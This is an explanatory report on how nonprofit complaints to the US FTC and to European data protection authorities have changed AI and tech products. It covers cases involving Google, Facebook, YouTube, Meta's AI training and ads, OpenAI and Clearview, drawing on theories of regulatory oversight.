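# Civil society complaints as outside oversight of AI products and frontier models

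## What is a civil society complaint, and how can it change a product?

A civil society complaint is a demand by a nonprofit organisation, independent of government and of the company concerned, that the company stop or change something in the public interest. Consumer associations, privacy campaigners and child-safety organisations have long made such demands of technology companies over tracking, data leaks and misleading advertising, and have made similar demands of AI developers since chatbots and image generators reached the mass market. These groups cannot inspect a company's servers, fine it or take its product off sale, so they have to get a regulator or court to act, or get the company itself to act under pressure from customers and the press.

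Civil society groups can try to change an AI product in three ways, which differ in practice in what the recipient must do next. In a regulatory complaint, a group asks a public authority to investigate a company for breaking a law that the authority enforces. A public letter is an open demand to a company or an authority, with no legal force of its own. In a lawsuit, a group takes the dispute to court.

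The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, chooses its own cases and does not owe complainants a decision. If it declines to act, nobody outside government can sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf, and have much the same freedom to refuse. By contrast, a European data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces privacy law, must handle a complaint from an affected person and report the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. The authority may still reject the complaint or take years to handle it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists citizen complaints to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, among the outside sources of information for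 enforcing the EU's AI Act. These authorities can ultimately impose fines or have a system withdrawn from the market.

A court must rule on a case, though it may rule only that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning the right to bring the case, which usually requires that the plaintiff has suffered harm. A plaintiff with standing can ask for money or for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The recipient of a public letter does not have to reply. Groups therefore often send the same facts to several places at once.

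### From a harm to a changed product

In a successful complaint, someone notices a harm, someone gathers evidence of it, a lawyer finds a law that applies, whoever receives the complaint agrees to act, and the company then changes the product.

In an invented example, a company sells a sleep-coaching app with an AI voice and promises to delete users' recordings after thirty days. In September, one user hears the coach mention a quarrel she described in April. She tells a consumer group, which opens twelve accounts and tells the coach a different made-up fact in each. Forty days later, the coach repeats nine of them. The legal claim is simple because breaking a promise to customers is a textbook example of deception. The group files complaints with the FTC and a state attorney general, and gives the story to a newspaper. The FTC does not respond, but the attorney general opens an inquiry.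 The company can now either delete the recordings as promised or remove the promise from its privacy policy. Either step would end the deception from then on, but changing the policy is cheaper and leaves the product as it was.

Real complaints fail at each of these points. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 disputes in which affected people, public interest groups, workers or regulators made explicit demands over an AI system. The cases were chosen because they were well documented, so complaints that failed quietly are probably missing, but the cases still show where complaints fail.

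Harm is easiest to notice when it is concrete and falls on one identifiable person. In a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applications, the alleged discrimination was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which isn't enough to reveal any pattern across applicants. Pi and colleagues list the case as unresolved.

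Evidence is harder to get for AI than in older fields of regulation. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other areas, and found that all of them give the auditor some access to confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products seldom have any. In Europe, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data, and that they depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. The sleep-app group did not need this access because the fault showed in the app's replies. If the company had used the old recordings only to train a different product, the group would probably have found nothing with its twelve test accounts.

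Even when complainants find a law that fits, the company may dispute that the law covers it. Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it merely supplied software and made no hiring decisions. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not reach it. Courts rejected both arguments, but the plaintiffs first had to spend time and money fighting them. Plaintiffs sometimes succeed under a law other than the one that best describes the harm. For example, Idaho used a formula to cut the care budgets of Medicaid recipients and called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs stopped attacking the formula's logic and successfully argued that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts.

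A recipient may decline to act because the case is weak or because it lacks staff or has other priorities. Even if it does act, the company or government involved may not comply. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe and falls outside their jurisdiction. In Idaho, the plaintiffs won a court-mandated replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully implemented it when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute.

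Strength at one link does not make up for weakness at another. Pi and colleagues found that a strong coalition could not substitute for an enforceable law, and that clear proof of harm was not enough when the institution had no feasible alternative to the disputed system. Proof mattered most early in a dispute, and enforcement power mattered most after a win. Four of their cases ended within a year, including those against the British algorithm that assigned school-leaving grades in 2020 and an eating-disorder charity's chatbot. In each, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution could easily back out. The last condition is harder to meet when a complaint asks an AI developer to hold back a flagship model rather than drop a feature. The developer would give up much more, and the benefit may be a harm that never happens.

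### Four routes to a change

When a company does change a product after a complaint, it may do so for quite different reasons.

A company that changes its product may be obeying a binding order from a court or regulator, with penalties if it disobeys. It may also have agreed to the change in a settlement. In the United States, a settlement with a regulator often takes the form of a consent order, in which the company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the FTC's action against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which ended in a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year consent order. A company may also act early to avoid an order or improve its position in a pending case. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, introduced age verification while lawsuits over harm to teenagers were still under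 way. Or a company may act to protect its reputation or sales without any legal threat, as the photo app FaceApp did when it dropped a "hot" filter that users had condemned as racist.

How long a change lasts depends on the route that produced it. A company faces penalties if it breaks a consent order, but it can bring back a feature it withdrew voluntarily. Xiao and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a discontinued feature is still gone or has returned in a modified form.

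Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often AI incidents lead to changes. They used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents that a public repository of AI controversies had collected up to December 2024. In 51% of incidents the party responsible made a public statement, in about 11% someone changed the system's design, and in 4% someone discontinued the product or feature. Advocacy groups started legal action in 44 incidents and regulators in only 23, but regulators imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. Xiao and colleagues conclude that cases brought by regulators are much more likely to have concrete consequences than private ones. The figures are approximate because the repository relies on news coverage, and the model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions and 79% of the actors behind them. Companies are listed as the initiators of 109 of the 112 design changes because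 only a company can redesign its own product, so the figures don't show how many of those companies had received a complaint.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists call oversight that depends on outsiders "fire alarm" oversight, a standard term from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Congress can routinely check an agency's work for problems, which the paper calls "police patrols", or it can investigate only when affected outsiders report a problem, as with a fire alarm. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) summarises the argument that Congress may still be in control when it seems to monitor nothing, because interest groups will report misbehaviour and the prospect of a report deters some of it.

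When this idea is applied to AI, the regulator takes the place of Congress and the company takes the place of the agency. A regulator on patrol would test AI products on a schedule, while one that relies on alarms would wait for complaints. (A group that the FTC has ignored can still complain to Congress about the FTC.) Among the inspection systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, public inspections tended to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, because agencies lacked the capacity to inspect everyone. Scheduled tests also miss problems they aren't designed to measure. The US standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition software regularly for years without checking whether error rates differed between demographic groups, until an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the gap. The software turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people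 up to 100 times more often than white men.

Alarms save the recipient effort because someone else does the monitoring, but that monitor may mislead. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem by placing policies on a line from 0 to 1. Congress and an informed outsider each have a favourite point on the line and prefer outcomes closer to it. Congress must choose between the status quo and an agency's proposal, but may not know where the proposal lies. The outsider does know, and reports to Congress.

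A hypothetical example shows why Congress might doubt a campaign group's report on an agency's proposal. Suppose policies run from 0, a total ban, to 1, no rules at all. The status quo is 0.5, Congress would like 0.3 and the group would like 0.1. The agency proposes a total ban. Congress prefers the status quo, which is 0.2 from its favourite point, to the ban, which is 0.3 away. The group prefers the ban, which is 0.1 from its favourite point, to the status quo, which is 0.4 away. The group therefore gains 0.3 if it can convince Congress that the ban is a moderate measure. If Congress knows the group's preferences, it has reason to doubt the report unless the group would lose more than 0.3 by lying.

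In general, a report is believable when the reporter wants what the recipient wants, when lying carries a penalty, or when making the report takes enough money or effort to show that the reporter means it. Bawn adds that the groups on either side of a regulatory fight nearly always hold more extreme views than the legislators and officials between them, and that everybody knows it. Recipients of a complaint about AI will therefore seldom be able to trust it because they share the group's preferences, and will have to rely on the group's reputation and on evidence they can check.

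On this theory, complaints should work when outsiders can see the trouble and prove it, and when the recipient has the power to punish the company. Some of their effect should be invisible, because a company that expects a complaint may never ship the offending feature. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, add that oversight that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm makes regulatory decisions biased and inconsistent when the signals are coarse and the subject is complex. Both conditions may well apply to AI regulation.

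### Organised complaints and the FTC's inbox

Most of the complaints that regulators receive come from individuals writing about their own problems, not as part of a campaign. FedScoop published a file of FTC complaints about OpenAI and ChatGPT, mostly from the summer of 2025. In it, people report that they cannot find the button to cancel a subscription, or that OpenAI charged them for seats they had already cancelled. Several object that OpenAI moved older models behind a paywall or into a more expensive plan. One user deleted an account by accident and wants the data back. Another, in Taiwan, followed ChatGPT's instructions and lost the contents of several storage drives, including evidence for a lawsuit. A parent describes an obscene joke the chatbot made during a conversation about a son's funeral. One complaint concerns a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address,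 a fraud with no apparent connection to the company.

Nearly all of these people have noticed a harm, but many get no further along the chain. Some offer as proof what ChatGPT told them about OpenAI's conduct, such as an "admission" that the company ignored their privacy settings. That is poor evidence, since a chatbot can produce a confession to almost anything and has no special knowledge of what the company does with data. A few complaints come close to professional work. One concerns an option OpenAI introduced in late July 2025 that let search engines index shared conversations. The writer describes the mechanism, cites the section of the FTC Act that might apply and asks for specific remedies, including a single control to revoke all shared links. By the writer's own account, OpenAI had already withdrawn the option after a public backlash, so the complaint did not cause that change.

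Bawn gives the theoretical reason to treat complaints from organised groups and individuals differently. An organised group has the expertise to understand what it is reporting, and because it expects to bring other complaints, it has something to lose if it is caught in a falsehood. An individual who writes once has neither, but individual complaints can be numerous and independent. If three hundred strangers separately report the same hidden charge, the pattern can be credible even if none of them has a reputation. The FTC keeps such reports in a database and looks for patterns instead of resolving them one by one. A good organised complaint often does this sorting for the regulator by collecting scattered experiences, testing them and linking them to a law.

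### Giving public interest groups a formal place

The fire-alarm theory assumes that the outsider's position is weak. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to change that position. They first model regulation as a game between an agency and a firm, using an example about sulphur pollution from the political scientist John Scholz. Each cell in the game's payoff table shows how much sulphur is removed from the air in a year and what the firm pays.

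| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is strict or flexible, and being strict gets the agency 25 more tons whether or not the firm evades. If both follow these incentives, they end up at 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than the 100 tons and $2 million they could have had by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the known way out is to play it repeatedly. An agency that is flexible until the firm cheats, and then strict until it stops, can keep both sides cooperating as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other.

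But having the same officials meet the same firm year after year is also how regulators get captured. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight an agency gives to the firm's interests alongside the public's. A small weight can be healthy, because the agency stops piling demands on a firm already doing its best. If the weight is too large, the agency would rather leave a cheating firm alone than punish it, and the firm cheats because it realises this.

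Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to make a public interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the firm, with three rights. The group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same statute as the regulator. It can therefore punish the firm directly, and it can also punish a regulator that ignores violations. Workplace safety is their plainest example. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, gets the report and can take enforcement action if the inspector will not. They wrote that most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along these lines.

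Public interest groups can be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping a group's seat open to challenge from rival groups and rival leaders, much as the threat of new competitors restrains a firm with few rivals. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare any better. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical and concede that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power base and no information. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) later argued for involving such groups on the more practical ground that they can fill in for regulators that lack capacity.

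If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, a complaint should work best where the complainant can see the regulator's evidence, take part in the settlement and go to court if the regulator does nothing. A group that files an AI complaint with the FTC has none of these rights. In Europe, the group may be able to demand an answer, but the AI Act does not entitle it to the company's data. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) similarly argues that civil society cannot replace state accountability and needs resources, information and institutional channels to do its own part. Until groups have those, their complaints will probably succeed mainly where the fault is visible from outside the company and they can prove it themselves, as with the sleep app that remembered April.

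## What have complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission changed?

Complaints to the FTC preceded binding orders against Google and Facebook, and a redesign of how YouTube handles children's videos. Each case took the agency more than a year, and the groups that complained got less than they had asked for. As far as is publicly known, complaints about GPT-4 and about Meta's chatbot have not led to any order.

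### From complaint to consent order

A group that complains to the FTC has to argue that a practice meets the legal test for either deception or unfairness. The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Outsiders usually find deception easier to show, as in the sleep-app example, because unfairness requires them to establish an injury and weigh it against the product's benefits.

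If FTC staff take up the matter, they normally don't announce the investigation. Their main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand. Like a subpoena, it can compel documents and testimony, but it can also require the company to answer questions in writing. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The commissioners then vote on whether they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. If they do, they can issue formal charges, which the FTC also calls a complaint.

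The company can fight the charges before an administrative law judge and later in a federal appeals court, or it can sign a consent order and give up its right to appeal. If it signs, the public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. The group that first complained can comment but has no more say than anyone else.

The FTC generally can't get a civil penalty for a company's first breach of the broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can ask a court for one each time a company violates a final order. Some narrower rules, including the one on children's privacy, allow penalties for a first breach.

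### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Buzz assembled each user's network from the people they emailed most and made those contacts public by default. For some users these included ex-spouses, patients or competitors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, complained to the FTC on 16 February.

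By then Google had made two rounds of changes after a user backlash, according to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*. In the second, on 13 February, Google stopped making users follow their contacts automatically and suggested people to follow instead. EPIC objected that other people could still follow a user automatically, leaving it to the user to block them.

The FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2011, just over 13 months after EPIC's complaint, and made it final that October. The FTC alleged that Google had enrolled some people in parts of Buzz even though they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox", and that it had broken its privacy policy by using Gmail data for a new purpose without asking. Google paid no fine. It had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get consent before sharing data in ways that contradicted earlier promises, and submit to independent audits every two years for 20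 years. It also had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, which no FTC settlement had required before.

The FTC mentioned EPIC's complaint in its announcement but did not say that the complaint had prompted the investigation. It did say that Google had changed Buzz in response to thousands of complaints from users. Users therefore deserve most of the credit for the quick fixes, while EPIC can claim at most part of the credit for the order. The order had little effect on Buzz itself, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Judge dismisses Google privacy lawsuit* described as defunct by early 2012.

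The Buzz order did matter for Google's other products. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order. The FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with a certain advertising cookie, and had then placed the cookie on their computers. Without the Buzz order, the FTC would have had to start with another settlement containing new promises from Google.

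### Why a group cannot make the FTC act

EPIC tried to make the FTC enforce the Buzz order and failed. In January 2012 Google announced that from 1 March it would combine the data it held on each user across its services. EPIC believed this would violate the order and sued the FTC on 8 February. Sixteen days later the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012).

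The judge, Amy Berman Jackson, relied on a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because judges are badly placed to assess the agency's budget, priorities and chances of winning. Congress can limit that freedom by writing guidelines for enforcement into the statute. EPIC argued that Congress had done so with a clause under which anyone who violates an FTC order "shall forfeit and pay" a penalty. Jackson answered that the clause puts a duty on the violator, not on the FTC.

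EPIC had also conceded that it never asked the FTC to act before suing, and the FTC told the court that it was reviewing Google's plan. If EPIC had asked first and waited for the review, it would have avoided those weaknesses but still lost on the main point. Jackson took no position on whether Google's plan broke the order, and said that EPIC's concerns might well be legitimate. Google went ahead with the plan on 1 March. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, EPIC would have been able to sue Google directly.

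### Facebook's two orders

EPIC and nine other organisations, including the American Library Association, had filed a complaint about Facebook on 17 December 2009, two months before the Buzz complaint. Facebook had just made public some information that users might have set to private, such as their lists of friends. According to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*, the groups argued that forcing this disclosure on users was unfair and that Facebook's policies on outside app developers were deceptive.

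The FTC announced a settlement on 29 November 2011, just over 23 months later. Its charges covered both subjects, along with several others, such as a "Verified Apps" programme that had not verified the apps' security. The FTC again noted that EPIC and other consumer groups had complained. The overlap makes it plausible that the groups influenced the case, although the FTC's staff could have seen the December 2009 change themselves.

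Under the order, Facebook had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, cut off access to users' material within 30 days of their deleting their accounts, and have its privacy programme audited every two years for 20 years. It did not have to reverse the change that had started the dispute. EPIC asked for that reversal during the comment period, along with consent to facial recognition, publication of the privacy reports, users' access to all the data held on them, and an end to secret tracking across the web. The FTC mentioned none of these when it summarised the final order in August 2012. EPIC later obtained Facebook's first outside assessment through a freedom-of-information request.

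According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began to violate the order within months. In late 2012 it removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that apps used by their friends could receive their data, but it kept sharing the data. Facebook promised in 2014 to end the practice, but the FTC alleged that some developers were still receiving such data in June 2018. That was eight and a half years after the groups had complained about developers' access, and the order, which required regular outside audits, had been in force for most of that time.

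Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year and almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. The FTC could seek such a sum because of the 2012 order, so the 2009 complaint may well have contributed to the fine. The announcement credits no civil society group, but EPIC (2019) says that a separate complaint it filed about facial recognition "contributed to" the settlement. The charges include an allegation that Facebook misled tens of millions of users about a facial recognition setting that was on by default, which fits EPIC's claim but does not prove it.

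The new order, which took effect in 2020, addressed some of the old one's weaknesses. The outside assessor must now gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. It must give its quarterly reports on those reviews to the FTC on request, but outside groups have no right to see them.

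### Children's videos on YouTube

The groups that complained about YouTube could use a more specific law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It requires online services directed at children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, including the identifiers that advertisers use to track people across the internet. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Advocates Who Filed the Privacy Complaint Against Google/YouTube Laud Improvements* (2019), the campaigners trace COPPA to a complaint that two of them filed against a children's website in 1996.

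In April 2018 the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood and the Center for Digital Democracy, supported by 21 other groups, complained to the FTC that YouTube was illegally tracking children who watched its videos. YouTube said it was a general-audience site. Many of its channels were clearly meant for small children, but the legal case also depended on what Google knew. The FTC and the New York attorney general cited a presentation in which Google told the toy company Mattel that YouTube was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. They also alleged that Google had told an advertising company that YouTube had no users under 13.

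Google settled for $170 million on 4 September 2019, 17 months after the complaint. The FTC thanked the coalition for a petition "providing valuable information", which is more credit than it gave EPIC in the Buzz or Facebook announcements. The coalition's leaders claimed to have forced the FTC to act, but they called the fine paltry. They estimated that YouTube earned $750 million a year from children's content, which would make the fine less than three months of that revenue.

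Critics of the YouTube settlement also disliked its remedy. Google had to build a system for channel owners to label their videos as made for children, but owners who did so stood to lose advertising income. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) reports that one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted the order to require a "technological backstop" to keep targeted advertising off children's videos.

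From January 2020, YouTube treated everyone who watched a children's video as a child, stopped showing personalised ads on those videos and switched off comments and notifications. It also began using machine learning to find videos that their creators had labelled wrongly. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says the settlement didn't require YouTube to use this software or to switch off comments and notifications. YouTube presented the changes as a response to the regulators' concerns, so it's reasonable to attribute them to the case, and partly to the complaint behind it.

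*COPPAcalypse?*, a study in *Management Science*, measured the effects by comparing children's channels with others among 5,066 leading American YouTube channels, before and after the change. Creators of children's content produced 18% less of it, and views of their channels fell by 20%. They also put less work into quality, with 28% less manual captioning, and the largest channels gained a bigger share of the audience. Children gained privacy, but they got fewer videos and the quality was somewhat lower. The study can't separate the effects of the settlement's terms from those of the steps YouTube added.

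### Using an old order against Meta's chatbot

The 2020 Facebook order gave the groups a way to challenge a new AI product. On 1 October 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose which ads and posts they saw. Someone who asked the chatbot about a family holiday might see hotel ads. A company representative quoted by Fortune (2025) said Meta wanted to be "super transparent" by giving notice, and Meta told the magazine it would not put ads inside the chats.

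On 30 October, 36 organisations asked the FTC to investigate the plan and suspend it until the investigation was over. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) argues that the 2020 order required Meta to give the FTC a privacy review of the new practice, and that the practice was unfair and deceptive. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal a person's health, relationships or politics, and Meta offered no way to opt out. The groups also asked the FTC to confirm publicly whether it had seen Meta's risk assessment.

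The letter had a real but narrow legal basis. The order requires Meta to assess a new practice and document its safeguards, but not to get the FTC's permission. Only Meta, the assessor and the FTC would know whether Meta had done the assessment properly. The deception claim was also harder to make because Meta had announced the change in advance. The groups replied that few people read corporate blogs, that the email to users was brief, and that Meta had offered AI features for two years without mentioning this use of the conversations.

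The groups had asked for a suspension before the launch, but Meta went ahead. In early 2026, Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reported that the new policy was in force and that neither Meta nor the FTC had immediately answered its questions. No public reply by the FTC to the letter has come to light. That doesn't rule out an inquiry, because investigations are normally secret and the Buzz settlement took 13 months.

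They had also asked the FTC to finalize its 2023 proposal to tighten the 2020 order and bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. The agency alleged, among other things, that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. The commissioners voted 3-0 for the proposal, but the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* notes that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the restriction on minors' data was closely enough related to Meta's earlier violations.

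Meta challenged the proceeding in court, where a judge refused to halt it. In January 2025 the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* rejected Meta's argument that the agency had no power to reopen the order. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, concurred. By October he chaired the FTC, and according to the groups' letter the agency had put the proceeding on hold. But in April 2026 the government was still resisting Meta's efforts to stop the case (Yuan and Swift, 2026, *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy settlement*). Almost three years after the proposal, none of its terms yet bound Meta.

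### The GPT-4 complaint

The first prominent attempt to use the FTC against a frontier model came on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit led by EPIC's former president Marc Rotenberg, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. The group called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI's technical documentation, which described GPT-4's tendency to produce false and biased text. The group therefore did not need inside access, but it could raise only the risks that OpenAI had chosen to disclose or that users could see.

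That July the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. The agency asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and about how OpenAI dealt with false statements about real people. These are ordinary consumer protection questions, and they overlap with only part of the complaint. The timing suggests that the complaint may have played a role, but the FTC did not say so, and the bug and the publicity around ChatGPT also gave it reasons to investigate.

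The FTC did not halt any releases, and OpenAI kept bringing out new models. More than three years after the complaint, no charges or settlement from the inquiry are publicly known. That is much longer than the 23 months between EPIC's Facebook complaint and the proposed order. The inquiry could still be open, or the FTC could have dropped it quietly, particularly since the Trump administration told the agency in its July 2025 AI plan to review investigations begun under the previous president. The FTC ordinarily keeps even the existence of an investigation confidential unless the company has disclosed it.

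### Complaints that led nowhere

The Google, Facebook and YouTube cases are well known because the FTC acted on them. When the FTC charged Google over its Buzz service, MediaPost's *Buzz* noted that privacy advocates had filed many earlier complaints about the company and that none had led to charges. One was EPIC's March 2009 complaint about Google's cloud computing services. In 2018 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate a secret formula for rating young tennis players, but the FTC is not known to have taken public action. EPIC mentioned that request when it announced a complaint about HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, and said it had brought "many similar" complaints.

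No one seems to have published a count of how many of EPIC's complaints the FTC acted on. A count would be hard to make, because the FTC may investigate a complaint for years and then close the case without telling the group that filed it.

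## What have European data protection complaints changed in AI products?

Privacy complaints in Europe preceded an eleven-month delay to Meta's AI training, Italy's block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and fines of about €100 million that the facial recognition company Clearview AI has not paid. The complaints only partly explain the delay, because Ireland's regulator had already raised objections with Meta.

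### The right to complain and to sue the regulator

The EU's privacy law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 77, people can complain to a data protection authority if they believe an organisation is handling data about them unlawfully. They can complain for free to the authority where they live, where they work or where the alleged violation took place.

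Article 78 gives complainants the right to sue an authority that neglects their complaint or leaves them without news of it for three months. EPIC had no such right when it sued the FTC over Google. But these lawsuits can also take a long time. In 2021 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed two complaints in Germany about news sites that made readers accept tracking or pay. Almost four years later neither regulator had decided, so the complainant sued both. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the two lawsuits as pending.

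Article 80 allows a nonprofit to represent the complainant. In the sleep-app example, the user could have authorised the consumer group to bring the case for her. noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, largely works this way. Belgium's regulator tried to dismiss one of its complaints, about a broadcaster's cookie banners, as an abuse of Articles 77 and 80. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, ordered the regulator to judge the complaint on its merits (EDPB, 2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026), called the decision unwelcome news for businesses.

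### Why so many cases go to Ireland

When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European base takes the lead. For Meta, Google, X and OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A Norwegian can still complain in Norway, but the Norwegian authority passes the case to Dublin. The DPC investigates and drafts a decision, the other authorities can object, and the Board settles any remaining dispute.

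Each step of a complaint can add years. noyb complained about Facebook's use of data for advertising on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) shared a draft decision in 2021, and several other authorities objected. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board ruled that Meta had no legal basis for the practice and told the DPC to investigate Facebook's use of sensitive data as well. The DPC sued the Board over that instruction and lost in January 2025, so part of the investigation still had to be done more than six and a half years after the complaint.

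Many other cases end in a settlement. The campaign group Ekō, in *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* (2026), quotes DPC figures showing that 83% of the 1,097 cross-border complaints the DPC had concluded as lead authority by September 2023 ended in "amicable resolution". The DPC described this outcome as being in the complainant's interests. A settlement may be the quickest way to help one person, but it leaves open whether the company may go on treating everyone else the same way. A Norwegian who had complained about Meta's advertising refused a settlement for that reason in May 2026.

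A new EU regulation will set time limits for cross-border cases opened after 2 April 2027. eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* gives the normal limit as 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. Complainants will also have a right to be heard and to see preliminary findings, which is part of what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups. noyb fears the new procedures will do more to confuse cases than to speed them up.

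### Training data at Meta and X

Companies had to give up different things in the main AI disputes, and the complaints did not always cause the changes that followed them.

| Dispute | Delay | Changed notice or opt-out | Lasting product change | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: training on posts | June 2024 to May 2025 | Clearer notice, easier objection form | None known | None |
| X: training Grok on posts | Suspension in August 2024 | None from the court case | X gave up one batch of posts | None from the court case |
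| OpenAI: false statements | None | None known | Web search, added before the 2025 complaint | None |
| Clearview: face database | None | None | None known in Europe | About €100 million, unpaid |
| DeepSeek: chatbot data | None | None known | Block on handling Italian users' data | None known |

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe on Facebook and Instagram. It would not ask for consent, relying instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows a company to use personal data if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The DPC reports in *DPC statement on Meta AI* that it found problems with the plan and raised them with Meta.

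Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* reports that Norway's regulator publicly questioned Meta's plan on 4 June 2024. Two days later, noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, asking the authorities to use an urgency procedure to stop the plan before it took effect on 26 June (noyb, 2024). Meta met the DPC on 13 June and announced a pause the next day.

noyb says its complaints prompted the DPC to halt the plan. The timing fits, but Agence Europe's *Meta abandons utilising users' personal data to train its AI model* attributes the pause to a request from the DPC, which had known about the plan since March. The complaints may have made the matter more urgent by involving ten other authorities. Nothing made public shows whether the DPC would have asked for a pause without them.

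Meta went ahead with the training in May 2025, still without asking for consent. It had made its notice clearer and its objection form easier to use. The 2024 form had required users to justify their objection, according to the Polish regulator UODO's statement *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence*. But noyb says Meta honoured only objections made before training began. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request to stop the training.

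noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop and threatened a collective lawsuit. It also commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, of whom only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. When noyb published its annual report in October 2026, the authorities had still not ruled on whether the training was legal, and the group was still deciding whether to sue. A late ruling would be hard to apply, because Meta has released models for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies.

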